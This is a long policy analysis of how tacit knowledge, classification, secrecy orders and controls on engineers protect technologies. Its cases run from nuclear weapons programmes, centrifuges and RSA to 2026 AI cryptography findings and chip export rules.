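These dates are weak evidence of how long the skill took to acquire. Every country in the table also had to produce its own nuclear material, which was a huge industrial task, and nobody knows how quickly the designers would have finished if they had been given the material. Resources also evidently mattered at least as much as personal contact with an earlier programme. Britain had by far the most contact but took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had none. Stalin gave the work enormous priority, while the British programme had less money and had to compete with other departments for staff.

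The foreign programmes' first tests also all seem to have succeeded, which is evidence against a theory that stresses how hard the skill is to recreate. Livermore, by contrast, failed at first, even though its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. Its first two tests, in 1953, fizzled, and it had no success until 1955. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new, so its failures are weak evidence of how hard it would have been to copy an existing design.

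MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify the conclusion themselves. They note that a later programme knows the task is possible, can ignore the routes that failed, and can learn some of the skills from civilian nuclear power or conventional weapons work. A cruder and quicker route may also exist. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper summary of the argument, says that South Africa took such shortcuts to some extent. Their evidence supports a delay of some years for most programmes but doesn't provide a way to calculate it.

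### When the holder forgets

A classified material code-named Fogbank, used in the American W76 submarine warhead, is a clear example of unused knowledge decaying. The United States made it until the late 1980s and then closed the plant. When it decided to refurbish the warheads, it no longer knew how to make the material. GAO reported in 2009 that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone with experience of it had retired or left.

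The agency built a new plant, but the first results were not good enough. According to a 2009 Los Alamos account, the engineers eventually found that the material depended on an impurity in one of the original ingredients, which modern processing removed. The people who ran the old plant had never known that the impurity mattered, so better records would have been of limited help. The problem delayed the refurbishment by at least a year and cost tens of millions of dollars, even though the country still had its laboratories, samples of the material and some of the former workers to ask, all of which a rival would have lacked.

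Designers' judgement can fade without their noticing. The United States stopped nuclear testing for about three years from 1958, and some senior staff left the laboratories. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people increasingly trusted their computer programs during this pause. When testing resumed, one underground test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons.

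*Repairing Credibility* (2012), by Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke, revises this picture. It describes how the American laboratories adapted after the last US nuclear test, in 1992, by basing confidence in the weapons on simulation and non-nuclear experiments. On this view, a laboratory that loses expertise can repair it, and the new skill may differ from the old one but do the same job. The Fogbank episode fits this quite well, since the engineers ended up understanding the material better than the people who first made it. But repair took money and a working institution. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) accordingly treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, which also includes materials and institutions.

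An official who restricts access to a stage for years should therefore check who still practises it, because a secret process with one factory and no orders may be lost even if foreigners never acquire it.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 Livermore asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources, to test how far public knowledge could take a newcomer. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country that might acquire the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the US government has declassified about it.

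David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just completed their doctorates, began the work in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory had planned on one year, but the work took three years part-time, or about three person-years. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers but had to avoid anything classified. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody would give away an answer through a facial expression.

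The laboratory judged the result a credible design. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer there, told the two remaining physicists that it would have produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima. Nobody built the device, and the test that ended the project in April 1967 was hypothetical.

Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that scientific know-how was not what limited a country. This seems right for design on paper, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that secrecy about basic design will hold. But the experiment left out most of the work in which MacKenzie and Spinardi found tacit knowledge. The three students never had to produce the nuclear material, shape it, assemble a weapon or find out why one had failed. Nautilus reports that when they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and weapons designers they never met worked out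 the result and sent it back. A country would have had to build the apparatus and learn to use it.

The three physicists were also unusually able. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The experimenters assumed a production complex with several hundred employees. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the design stage was weakly protected, but it provides almost no evidence about manufacture.

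### Centrifuges and fighter aircraft

Manufacturing is not always well protected either. R. Scott Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) examines the history of gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, in twenty countries. Kemp found that small teams with modest resources had repeatedly built basic centrifuges, often without much foreign help. He concluded that supply controls had protected less than governments assumed, and that whether a state wanted a weapon mattered more.

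Iran's experience shows how a team can work out missing tacit knowledge for itself. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) describes how many of Iran's early centrifuges destroyed themselves, and the engineers could not see why. They eventually found that technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands, and that traces of sweat had unbalanced the machines. An experienced colleague could have told them this on the first day. Without one, they lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks. This was the kind of tacit knowledge that Collins described, but it gave very little protection, because the Iranians could keep breaking centrifuges until they understood the problem.

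Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli reached nearly the opposite conclusion about advanced weapons in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). They compared Imperial Germany's response to the British battleship *Dreadnought* before the First World War with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Germany caught up quickly, but China took far longer and still had trouble with the engines, despite extensive spying and access to the world market. The Gillis attribute this to weapons becoming much more complex. A modern fighter has so many parts that affect one another that most of the difficulty lies in making them work together, and the knowledge of how to do this belongs to large organisations that have done it before. As a result, they argue, stolen files and skills from civilian industry help less than they used to.

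Both findings can be true, because tacit knowledge protects a technology much better when a rival has to match the leader than when it only has to cross a fixed threshold. An old, inefficient centrifuge still enriches uranium, and a state can make up for poor machines by building more of them. A fighter, however, has to beat the other side's current fighter, so the standard rises every year and a copy of an old one is not good enough.

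Intelligence agencies made this mistake before the 1991 Gulf War. Dennis suggests that they assumed Iraq would begin where other countries had left off, and did not expect it to go back to an enrichment method from the Manhattan Project. The method was very slow by modern standards, but it might have produced enough uranium for a bomb in time.

### Skill that moves into machines

The skill a stage requires usually falls as the technology matures. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard method of copying DNA. In its early years, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine, and a user today needs only to learn the machine. Any estimate of the protection tacit knowledge gives therefore holds only for a limited time. Equipment makers can shorten that time for everyone by building the skill into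 their machines, which is one more reason to watch keystone equipment.

A state can buy equipment without acquiring the skill to use it. Before 1991 Iraq bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and other equipment from Western companies for its nuclear weapons programme. It also collected the open literature and obtained useful computer programs. After some fifteen years it still had no bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of this failure to a shortage of skilled people, though an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed Iraq's reactor and forced it to take a harder route to a bomb. The machines Iraq had bought were general-purpose, and its engineers had to work out for themselves how to use them together.

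AI models might now supply some of the missing skill, since a user can describe a failure or send a photograph and ask what went wrong. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks to complete five practical biology tasks without human guidance. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of the time, with the developers' safety filters switched off.

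The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI as without it. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62.

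There were clearer signs that AI helped with the intermediate steps, as the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 that the researchers tracked. In growing cells, a routine procedure, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. That difference was just short of the usual standard of significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. It did worse where it needed the model to choose exact materials, because the model's choices were often wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This is perhaps not surprising for a manual skill, since video is closer than text to watching someone work.

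Officials should not rely heavily on this result. Models have improved a lot since the summer of 2025, and people have become better at using them. The participants were also beginners with eight weeks, while a rival state would employ trained engineers for years. They would ask better questions and spot more of the wrong answers, so AI might well help them more. The trial does suggest that a model's score on written questions is a poor guide to what its users can do at a bench. It would be sensible to repeat this kind of trial with current models and experienced staff, on the stage that the state wants to protect.

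### Signs of strong and weak protection

There is no formula for estimating how many years of protection tacit knowledge gives, but the cases suggest questions an official can ask the people who run a stage and others who have tried to copy it.

| Question | Protection is probably strong if | Protection is probably weak if |
|---|---|---|
| Have capable outsiders tried with documents alone? | They failed until they visited or hired someone | Some succeeded |
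| How long does a qualified newcomer take to become useful? | Years | Weeks |
| How does a team learn from failure? | Trials are slow, costly or hard to interpret | Trials are cheap and the cause can be found |
| How good must the rival's version be? | As good as the current best | Good enough to work |
| Can the rival buy the skill in a machine? | The machine needs experienced staff to set it up and adjust it | The machine works on delivery |
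| What else does the rival make? | Nothing similar | Products that need many of the same skills |
| Could the holder restart after a long break? | Only by relearning the process | Yes, from its records |

The question about failure probably deserves the most weight. A team that can run ten trials a week will work out most of what its teachers withheld, but the same gaps in knowledge may delay it by years if each trial takes months and uses up expensive material.

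An estimate can start with the time the leader originally needed, since the nuclear programmes show that a follower with documents does not necessarily go faster. The official can then subtract time for dead ends the rival will now avoid, skills it has from neighbouring industries and machines it can buy. If the rival is short of money or trained people, the official can add time. The leader's own experts can help with the estimate, but they can be badly wrong. The physicist Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised a friend not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy.

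The estimate also assumes that the people who hold the tacit knowledge stay where they are. They take it with them when they leave, which is why Chinese companies have recruited engineers from ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Dennis describes an American physicist in the 1930s who wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, and brought in a graduate of the Berkeley laboratory that had invented it instead of relying on the published papers. States have more often sent their own people abroad to learn. Carrigan found that countries with successful nuclear programmes almost never recruited foreigners for significant work, and instead trained many of their first scientists in foreign laboratories, often under civilian programmes. An estimate that counts only departing experts therefore leaves out the knowledge that visiting students take home.

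By these signs, tacit knowledge strongly protects single-crystal turbine blades, because trials are slow, a rival has to match current engines, and the knowledge is spread across large teams. It protects basic centrifuges much less, and it gives AI model weights almost no protection once somebody has copied them.

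## Placing a stage under secrecy while research stays open

Tacit knowledge is hard for a rival to copy because nobody has written it down. A drawing, a set of measurements or a mathematical proof can reach a rival within hours, so a state that wants to keep it from rivals has to make it secret by law. It is hard to do this for one stage of a technology without hindering the research around it.

### Three legal routes to secrecy

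The United States has three main procedures for making knowledge secret. They differ in whose knowledge they cover and in what happens when no official makes a decision.

Classification is the usual way to place a stage under secrecy. In the United States, a 2009 executive order lets authorised officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much its release could damage national security. The order applies only to information that the government owns or controls, or that others produce for it. It also forbids officials to classify basic research with no clear connection to national security. For a large programme, officials separate the secret stage from the open ones by writing a classification guide, which gives each item of the technology a level. A guide for a new radar might leave its existence and general principle open but make its range Secret.

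**Restricted data** is a category that Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to produce energy, except for whatever the government has chosen to release. Because Congress made the whole subject secret by default, officials only have to decide what to release. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret without anyone classifying it, even, in theory, when a physicist works it out at home without a clearance or a government grant.

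Physicists started keeping nuclear secrets before the government did. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) recounts how Leo Szilard and others persuaded colleagues to withhold results that might help Nazi Germany build a bomb. Some of these results concerned graphite, which can slow down the neutrons in a reactor. German physicists ignored graphite and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. They might have chosen differently if they had seen the American results, though a misleading German measurement also contributed to their choice. This voluntary secrecy was possible because few people did this research and most of them feared the same enemy.

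The third procedure, the **secrecy order**, applies to private inventors. Patent examiners send any application that might matter to national security to the defence agencies for review. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the patent office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. Congress had granted this power in both world wars, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended it to peacetime. An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. Inventors can appeal within the government and claim compensation. If they disclose the invention, they risk losing the patent and going to prison for up to two years.

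*Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table the Federation of American Scientists compiles from patent office figures, shows 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024. The office had issued 356 new orders in the previous twelve months, almost three times as many as the year before, mostly for the Navy and the Air Force. About four in ten were of a milder type for export-controlled data, which lets the applicant use the invention fairly widely within the country. *Your patent sucks*, a recorded talk, gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025. The increase exactly matches the 102 new orders and 30 withdrawals that the anonymous web page *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024) lists for that fiscal year.

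Most secrecy orders cover inventions made with government support (FAS, 2016), so they rarely surprise the inventor. The patent office imposed none on private inventors in fiscal 2024 and, according to the talk, 18 in fiscal 2025. It is hard to judge whether these numbers are too high because the government has not released its current criteria (FAS, 2018).

| | Classification | Restricted data | Secrecy order |
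|---|---|---|---|
| Whose knowledge it reaches | The government's own and its contractors' | Anyone's, on nuclear subjects | That of anyone who applies for a US patent |
| When secrecy begins | When an official decides | When someone creates the information | When the patent office issues the order |
| How it ends | On a date or event the official sets, normally within 25 years | When the government decides to release it | After a year, unless the agency renews it |
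| Main gap | Private work | Information already in public | Inventors who never apply |

### The Smyth Report

In August 1945 the US Army had days to divide the technology of the atomic bomb into open and secret parts. Hundreds of thousands of people had worked on the bomb, and some of the scientists were likely to start talking. Six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the army released a book-length account by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had commissioned the account the year before.

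Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worked from written rules. A passage had to help readers understand the project or be useful to American scientists. It also had to reveal little. It met this second requirement if competent scientists already knew the information or could deduce it, if it had no real bearing on making bombs, or if a small group in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year. The last test required an estimate of lead time.

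The Smyth Report explained nuclear fission, the chain reaction and the general methods of producing bomb material. It left out most of the engineering, chemistry and metallurgy, and nearly everything about how the weapons worked. Smyth wanted citizens to know enough to decide what to do about the bomb. Groves also wanted the report to set the limits of what his staff could discuss.

Critics in Congress and elsewhere thought the Smyth Report had revealed far too much to the Soviet Union. Soviet publishers printed tens of thousands of copies in Russian, and readers could see which production methods had worked. Removing material afterwards made things worse. The army's first printing included a remark about a problem in the plutonium reactors, and the commercial edition a few weeks later left it out. The Russian translation included the remark, so somebody in Moscow had apparently compared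 the two editions and noticed what the Americans had removed.

The damage was probably small, because the spy Klaus Fuchs had already given the Soviet Union a much fuller description. Historians have instead complained that, because the physics was the safest part to publish, the report left the public thinking physicists had built the bomb more or less by themselves. Most of the money and effort had actually gone into industrial plants.

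### The rule for fundamental research

Smyth could sort finished work. A peacetime government has to decide about thousands of research grants before anybody knows the results.

The American rule grew out of an argument in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was exploiting Western science. In August 1982, researchers withdrew about a hundred papers from an optics conference in San Diego because the Defense Department objected. The National Academies panel that called for drastic cuts to the Pentagon's list, chaired by former Cornell University president Dale Corson, reported the following month. It agreed that much American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but found that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. The panel argued that the country would gain more security from staying ahead than from hiding its research.

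The Corson report recommended leaving most university research open and classifying the little that needed it. It also described a narrow grey area between the two, where the sponsoring agency could, for example, review a paper before publication and ask for changes but not block publication.

Under President Reagan's directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), the products of federally funded fundamental research were to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and where national security required control, agencies were to use classification. Agencies had to consider whether to classify research before awarding a grant, and review their grants periodically. A university could then turn down secret work in advance, rather than discover halfway through that its students couldn't publish their theses.

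The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as distinct from proprietary research and from industrial development, design, production and product use. The boundary is roughly where the Bucy report would have put it, with science on the open side and know-how on the other. But the definition depends on what people in a field usually publish. If companies stop publishing, as leading AI developers have with many of their newest methods, the same kind of research may no longer count as fundamental.

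The directive also made an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which include export control law. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive and its covering memorandum left the administration a loophole. In practice, the EAR now contain a matching exemption for research intended for publication. Researchers lose the exemption if they accept a sponsor's right to block publication, so universities read their contracts closely.

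Officials have repeatedly had to remind their own agencies of the rule. After the attacks of September 2001, military sponsors began attaching restrictions to unclassified work. The Defense Department told them to stop in a memorandum reported in *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* (Aftergood, 2008), and issued a nearly identical one in 2010. That same year, President Obama set up a government-wide system for "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. The National Academies consider that this system has blurred the line for fundamental research. It has in effect brought back the grey area without the limits that the Corson panel wanted.

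In 2025 and 2026 the argument has been more about people and private laboratories than about papers. Since 2023 the Defense Department has screened researchers' foreign ties before funding their fundamental research. This is compatible with the wording of NSDD-189 because researchers can still publish what they like, but to someone who loses a grant this way it may seem little different from a limit on publication. Private laboratories are a larger gap, because the directive covers federally funded research and AI companies now fund much of the relevant mathematics and computer science themselves.

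### What wartime secrecy orders did to invention

Secret research, apart from patents, leaves few traces that anyone can count, so advocates of openness usually argue from principle. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied more than 11,000 secrecy orders that the US patent office issued during the Second World War, covering about one application in 25. In the most affected fields, including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, the orders covered more than half of all applications at the height of the war. Any one of four reviewing agencies could impose an order, but all four had to agree to lift it. Few orders ended before 30 November 1945, when the office cancelled nearly all of them at once.

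Gross, an economist at Duke University, found records of 8,475 of these secret applications, 6,353 of which had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because most of them stayed secret. Comparing the rest directly with open patents would have been misleading because officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as they cited typical patents of the same type and year.

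He used the dates instead. Since nearly all the orders ended on the same day, an invention from 1940 had typically been secret for years and one from early 1945 only for months. The estimate subtracts one difference from another:

effect of shorter secrecy = (secret − open, filed in 1945) − (secret − open, filed in 1940)

Each bracket compares citations of patents in the same technical class and filing year. A positive result means inventions were cited more when they spent less time under secrecy.

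Among organisations and inventors without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than secret patents from 1940. The difference came mainly from inventions that followed three or four years later, and it then faded. Secrecy seems to have deprived these technologies of a generation of follow-on work before other inventors took up the work. Gross found no such pattern for patents that officials had reviewed but left open, which makes it more likely that secrecy itself was responsible.

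Government contractors showed no detectable loss. They could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. This is perhaps the most useful finding for an official designing a control, because secrecy may do much less harm when the people able to build on an invention can still see it. But contractors also had a paying customer, so the sharing may not explain all of the difference.

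Companies with a high share of their patent applications in a field under secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting there, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small companies and those without government contracts. Gross can't be sure whether these companies stopped inventing or kept inventing without applying for patents. He leans towards the first explanation because large companies would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets.

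Sales suffered too, at least at Du Pont, the chemical company with the most secrecy orders. Gross searched its product catalogues for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical catalogue, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the two groups no longer differed significantly.

To test whether the orders had kept the inventions secret, Gross tracked new technical words from the titles of secret patents. Use of these words in other patents and in books rose sharply only from 1945, when the orders ended, and he concludes that the policy worked. This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of print, but it can't show what spies obtained, and other wartime security rules may have contributed. The policy's harms are therefore better established than its benefit, but they were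 also measured in wartime. Between 2005 and 2015 the patent office issued only 1,171 orders on 5.8 million applications, too few to slow invention much in general, whatever their effect on the people who received them.

### How secrets get out

Even a well-kept secret lasts only until someone else has the same idea. Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in a classified paper that this was unnecessary in principle, and in 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method. It uses two large prime numbers, which a computer can easily multiply but which are extremely hard to recover from the product. The recipient publishes the product, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret the primes, which are needed to decrypt it.

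GCHQ kept this secret until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described essentially Cocks's method in 1977. The method, named RSA after their initials, has protected much of the internet's traffic. Adleman (2024), in *Darwin Turing Dawkins*, recalls that the work brought the three into conflict with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, which they had never heard of. By then, *Scientific American* had already published their offer to send the paper to anyone who mailed a stamped envelope to MIT.

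Britain gained about four years by keeping its method of public-key encryption secret, but GCHQ made little use of the method in that time. Five academics without access to the secret work found it independently, needing only an interest in the problem. Uranium enrichment is different, because a rival who has the idea must still build the plant. Secrecy is therefore likely to be short-lived when a stage consists only of an idea, and an official should ask what the state will do with the few years it gains.

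In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had written it from published material and interviews. The government argued that the article contained restricted data, regardless of where he had found it, and a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily blocked publication. During the appeal, a researcher found sensitive weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library, where officials had put them by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November.

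As a result, no higher court ever ruled on whether "born secret" is constitutional when applied to a private citizen's own deductions. The case also showed a practical problem with suppressing such work, because by going to court the government revealed to the public that an obscure magazine had obtained something important.

Overclassification weakens secrecy more slowly. Officials who classify have the same incentive to include too much as the experts who compiled the Pentagon's list, and wartime patent reviewers admitted a tendency to "play it safe". In 1970 a Defense Science Board task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz estimated that classified technical information was unlikely to stay secure for five years and might well get out within one. It thought the government could cut the amount of such information by as much as 90 per cent. A federal commission under Senator Daniel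 Patrick Moynihan concluded in 1997 that people would respect the important secrets more if there were fewer unimportant ones. More secrets also require more cleared people to handle them, any of whom may talk.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, American AI companies had two sets of findings about cryptography. Anthropic, one of these companies, published the first set, while the companies and the US government withheld the second.

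The published results concern lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST, the US standards agency, has based new encryption standards on certain lattice problems because they are so hard to solve. These standards are meant to withstand future quantum computers. An Anthropic model found a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems much faster than anyone had thought possible as the problems grow larger. Anthropic showed the results to outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. On the day of publication, the Cryptography Incident Review Group explained in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that, against the current standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already far from practical. The group advised users to continue moving to the new standards.

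On 2 December three US cybersecurity bodies, including the NSA, announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the officials did not name the systems and saw no immediate and widespread threat, but told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. In a joint statement with OpenAI three days later, Anthropic (2026) said the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice results and didn't affect the new standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

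There is a good case for this secrecy. The replacement already exists but takes years to install, so each month that attackers don't know the method gives people more time to install it. Unlike secrecy about a weapon design, this secrecy has a natural end, because the findings become mostly harmless once everyone has switched, although messages recorded before then would remain exposed. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the replacement by mid-2027.

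The silence has made it harder for everyone else to use the time well. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that NIST's statement of 3 December named no algorithms and apparently addressed only the published lattice work. He fears that people will rush the upgrade and break important systems. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that the problem may lie in elliptic-curve encryption, one of the two main systems on the web. If he is right, attackers could also learn where to look from the advice to defenders, much as readers could from the remark missing from the Smyth Report.

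The companies' statement gives another reason for doubt, because if two laboratories found weaknesses independently within months, a third could as well. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, cites estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. GCHQ's method stayed ahead of the academics for four years, but states would be unwise to count on a similar lead now.

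Two unnamed sources in the same story said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The agency is reportedly also considering security clearances for such work and a first look at any significant findings. Barrett (2026) reported on 8 December, in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, that the NSA has denied slowing AI. But DiMolfetta (2026) noted, in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

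The legal basis for such rules is unclear. Classification does not normally cover research that a company funds itself, the restricted data category covers only nuclear subjects, and a secrecy order requires a patent application. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA means its proposals as formal requirements or who would enforce them. For now the arrangement seems to depend on the companies' cooperation, and they have reasons to cooperate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government was right to make these decisions.

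Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans cannot: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He is probably right in the long run, but the effort could still cause a delay long enough to replace the weak systems. A pause on all such research is harder to defend than silence about particular findings, since it also stops the people who would discover the next weakness before an enemy does. Many of these people are not American, and one of Reuters' sources said the government could classify the work of some foreign cryptographers at these companies and then forbid them to read it.

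## Controlling the movement of skilled engineers

Classification and secrecy orders restrict information, but they do much less to stop an engineer who takes no documents from resigning and joining a foreign competitor. To protect a stage that depends on tacit knowledge, a state has to restrict people, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

| Tool | What it restricts | Who falls outside it | Main cost |
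|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed export licence | Showing controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the country | Citizens and permanent residents | Slower hiring, and recruits who go elsewhere |
| US persons rule | Americans' work for advanced Chinese chip plants | Anyone without US citizenship or residence | Some Americans lose their jobs |
| Security clearance | Access to classified work | Staff on unclassified private work | A small pool of staff and long waits |
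| Trade secret prosecution | Taking or using a company's secrets | People who carry only skill, or are already abroad | It usually comes after the loss |
| Limits on foreign jobs and travel | Leaving with the knowledge | Foreigners who have gone home | The profession becomes less attractive |

### Foreign engineers inside the country

The Bureau of Industry and Security uses a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency to decide whether a deemed export needs a licence. An Indian engineer who becomes British therefore counts as British, even if he keeps his Indian passport. The rule is easy to administer, but a person's latest citizenship or residency is a poor predictor of where they will take their knowledge.

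Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might end up elsewhere. The employee must stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. In 2025, export licence applications of all kinds took 62 days on average, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. Companies with many foreign staff also write a technology control plan, which sets out who may enter which rooms and open which files, and how the company screens and trains people. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) recommends that AI developers adapt these plans by recording employees' prompts to unreleased models and the models' outputs, since a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file.

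When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it excluded deemed exports, so companies did not need a licence under the new rule before showing the related technology to Chinese nationals in the United States. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), officials judged that the national security benefit of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk that some of the technology would leak. BIS kept the exclusion after asking for public comments, which mostly supported it.

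The inspector general objected that nobody was managing the risk, but did not dispute the decision itself. BIS relied on companies to limit access and had no programme for checking whether they did. The criticism seems fair, because a state that trusts companies' internal controls instead of licensing each engineer could inspect a sample of those controls at little cost.

### Americans working for Chinese chipmakers

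The same October 2022 rule restricted what Americans could do for Chinese chip plants. BIS already had the power to stop Americans from helping foreign countries build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, even if no American goods were involved. It applied this power to advanced chips, reasoning that work on them could support such weapons.

*Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the current rules. A "US person" is a citizen, a permanent resident, an American company or anyone physically in the United States. US persons need a licence to deliver foreign-made equipment or materials to a Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced chips, to authorise such a delivery, or to install, maintain or repair the equipment there. They also need a licence to deliver certain advanced machines to any plant in China. BIS refuses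 most applications unless they fall under an exception. Clerical work is exempt, and so is assembling, testing or packaging chips if this does not make them more advanced.

RANE's *The U.S. Deals China's Semiconductor Sector With Its Biggest Blow Yet* (2022) cites reports that ASML and the American equipment maker Lam Research had pulled their American engineers out of China within two weeks of the rule. An analysis in the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest describes a wave of resignations at Chinese memory-chip makers, including senior managers. The rule doesn't forbid Americans to work for these companies, but it was unclear which parts of their jobs it covered, and few people wanted to risk a court case.

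In 2023 BIS exempted individuals who work for companies that are based in the United States or a close partner country and are not majority-owned from China. An American at ASML may therefore service a machine in China if Dutch law allows it, but could not do so as an employee of a Chinese firm. Morrison Foerster lists no change to this rule among the chip controls of November 2026.

The rule removed experienced people quickly and at little cost to the government. But their colleagues kept the knowledge these people had already passed on, and the rule did not apply to the much larger number of engineers without an American passport or residence permit.

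### How other countries hold their specialists

Taiwan relies heavily on criminal law. A 2022 amendment to its National Security Act created a list of "national core key technologies" and set prison terms of up to 12 years for stealing them on behalf of a foreign power. People who work on these technologies with government funding need permission to travel to China, and may still need it for up to three years after leaving the job.

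The first case against a company under the act concerned technology taken from TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. Chen Li-ming had left TSMC for the Taiwanese branch of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking equipment. He then obtained details of TSMC's newest process from former colleagues to help his new employer win equipment orders. In April 2026 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison and fined Tokyo Electron about $4.8 million. According to the Taipei Times (2026), the court suspended the fine for three years and sentenced three TSMC engineers to two, three and six years. The defendants could appeal.

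The secrets went to a supplier in a friendly country, and everyone involved could have passed a check for Chinese connections. The sentences will probably deter others. They may also make engineers nervous about ordinary conversations between chipmakers and equipment makers, which have to share a lot of information to get new machines working. The broadcaster TVBS concluded that informal sharing among insiders was over.

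South Korea combines prosecution with contracts. A 2022 law lets companies in strategic industries designate key engineers and sign contracts that bar them from joining a foreign competitor for a set period. In July 2025 the country raised the maximum fine for leaking a core technology abroad to 6.5 billion won, about $4.7 million. Prosecutors also no longer have to prove that the defendant's purpose was to send the technology abroad, only that the defendant knew it would go there. That December, prosecutors charged ten people over the transfer of Samsung memory-chip technology to the Chinese company CXMT. They alleged that one researcher had copied out hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand, which monitoring computers or telephones would not have caught.

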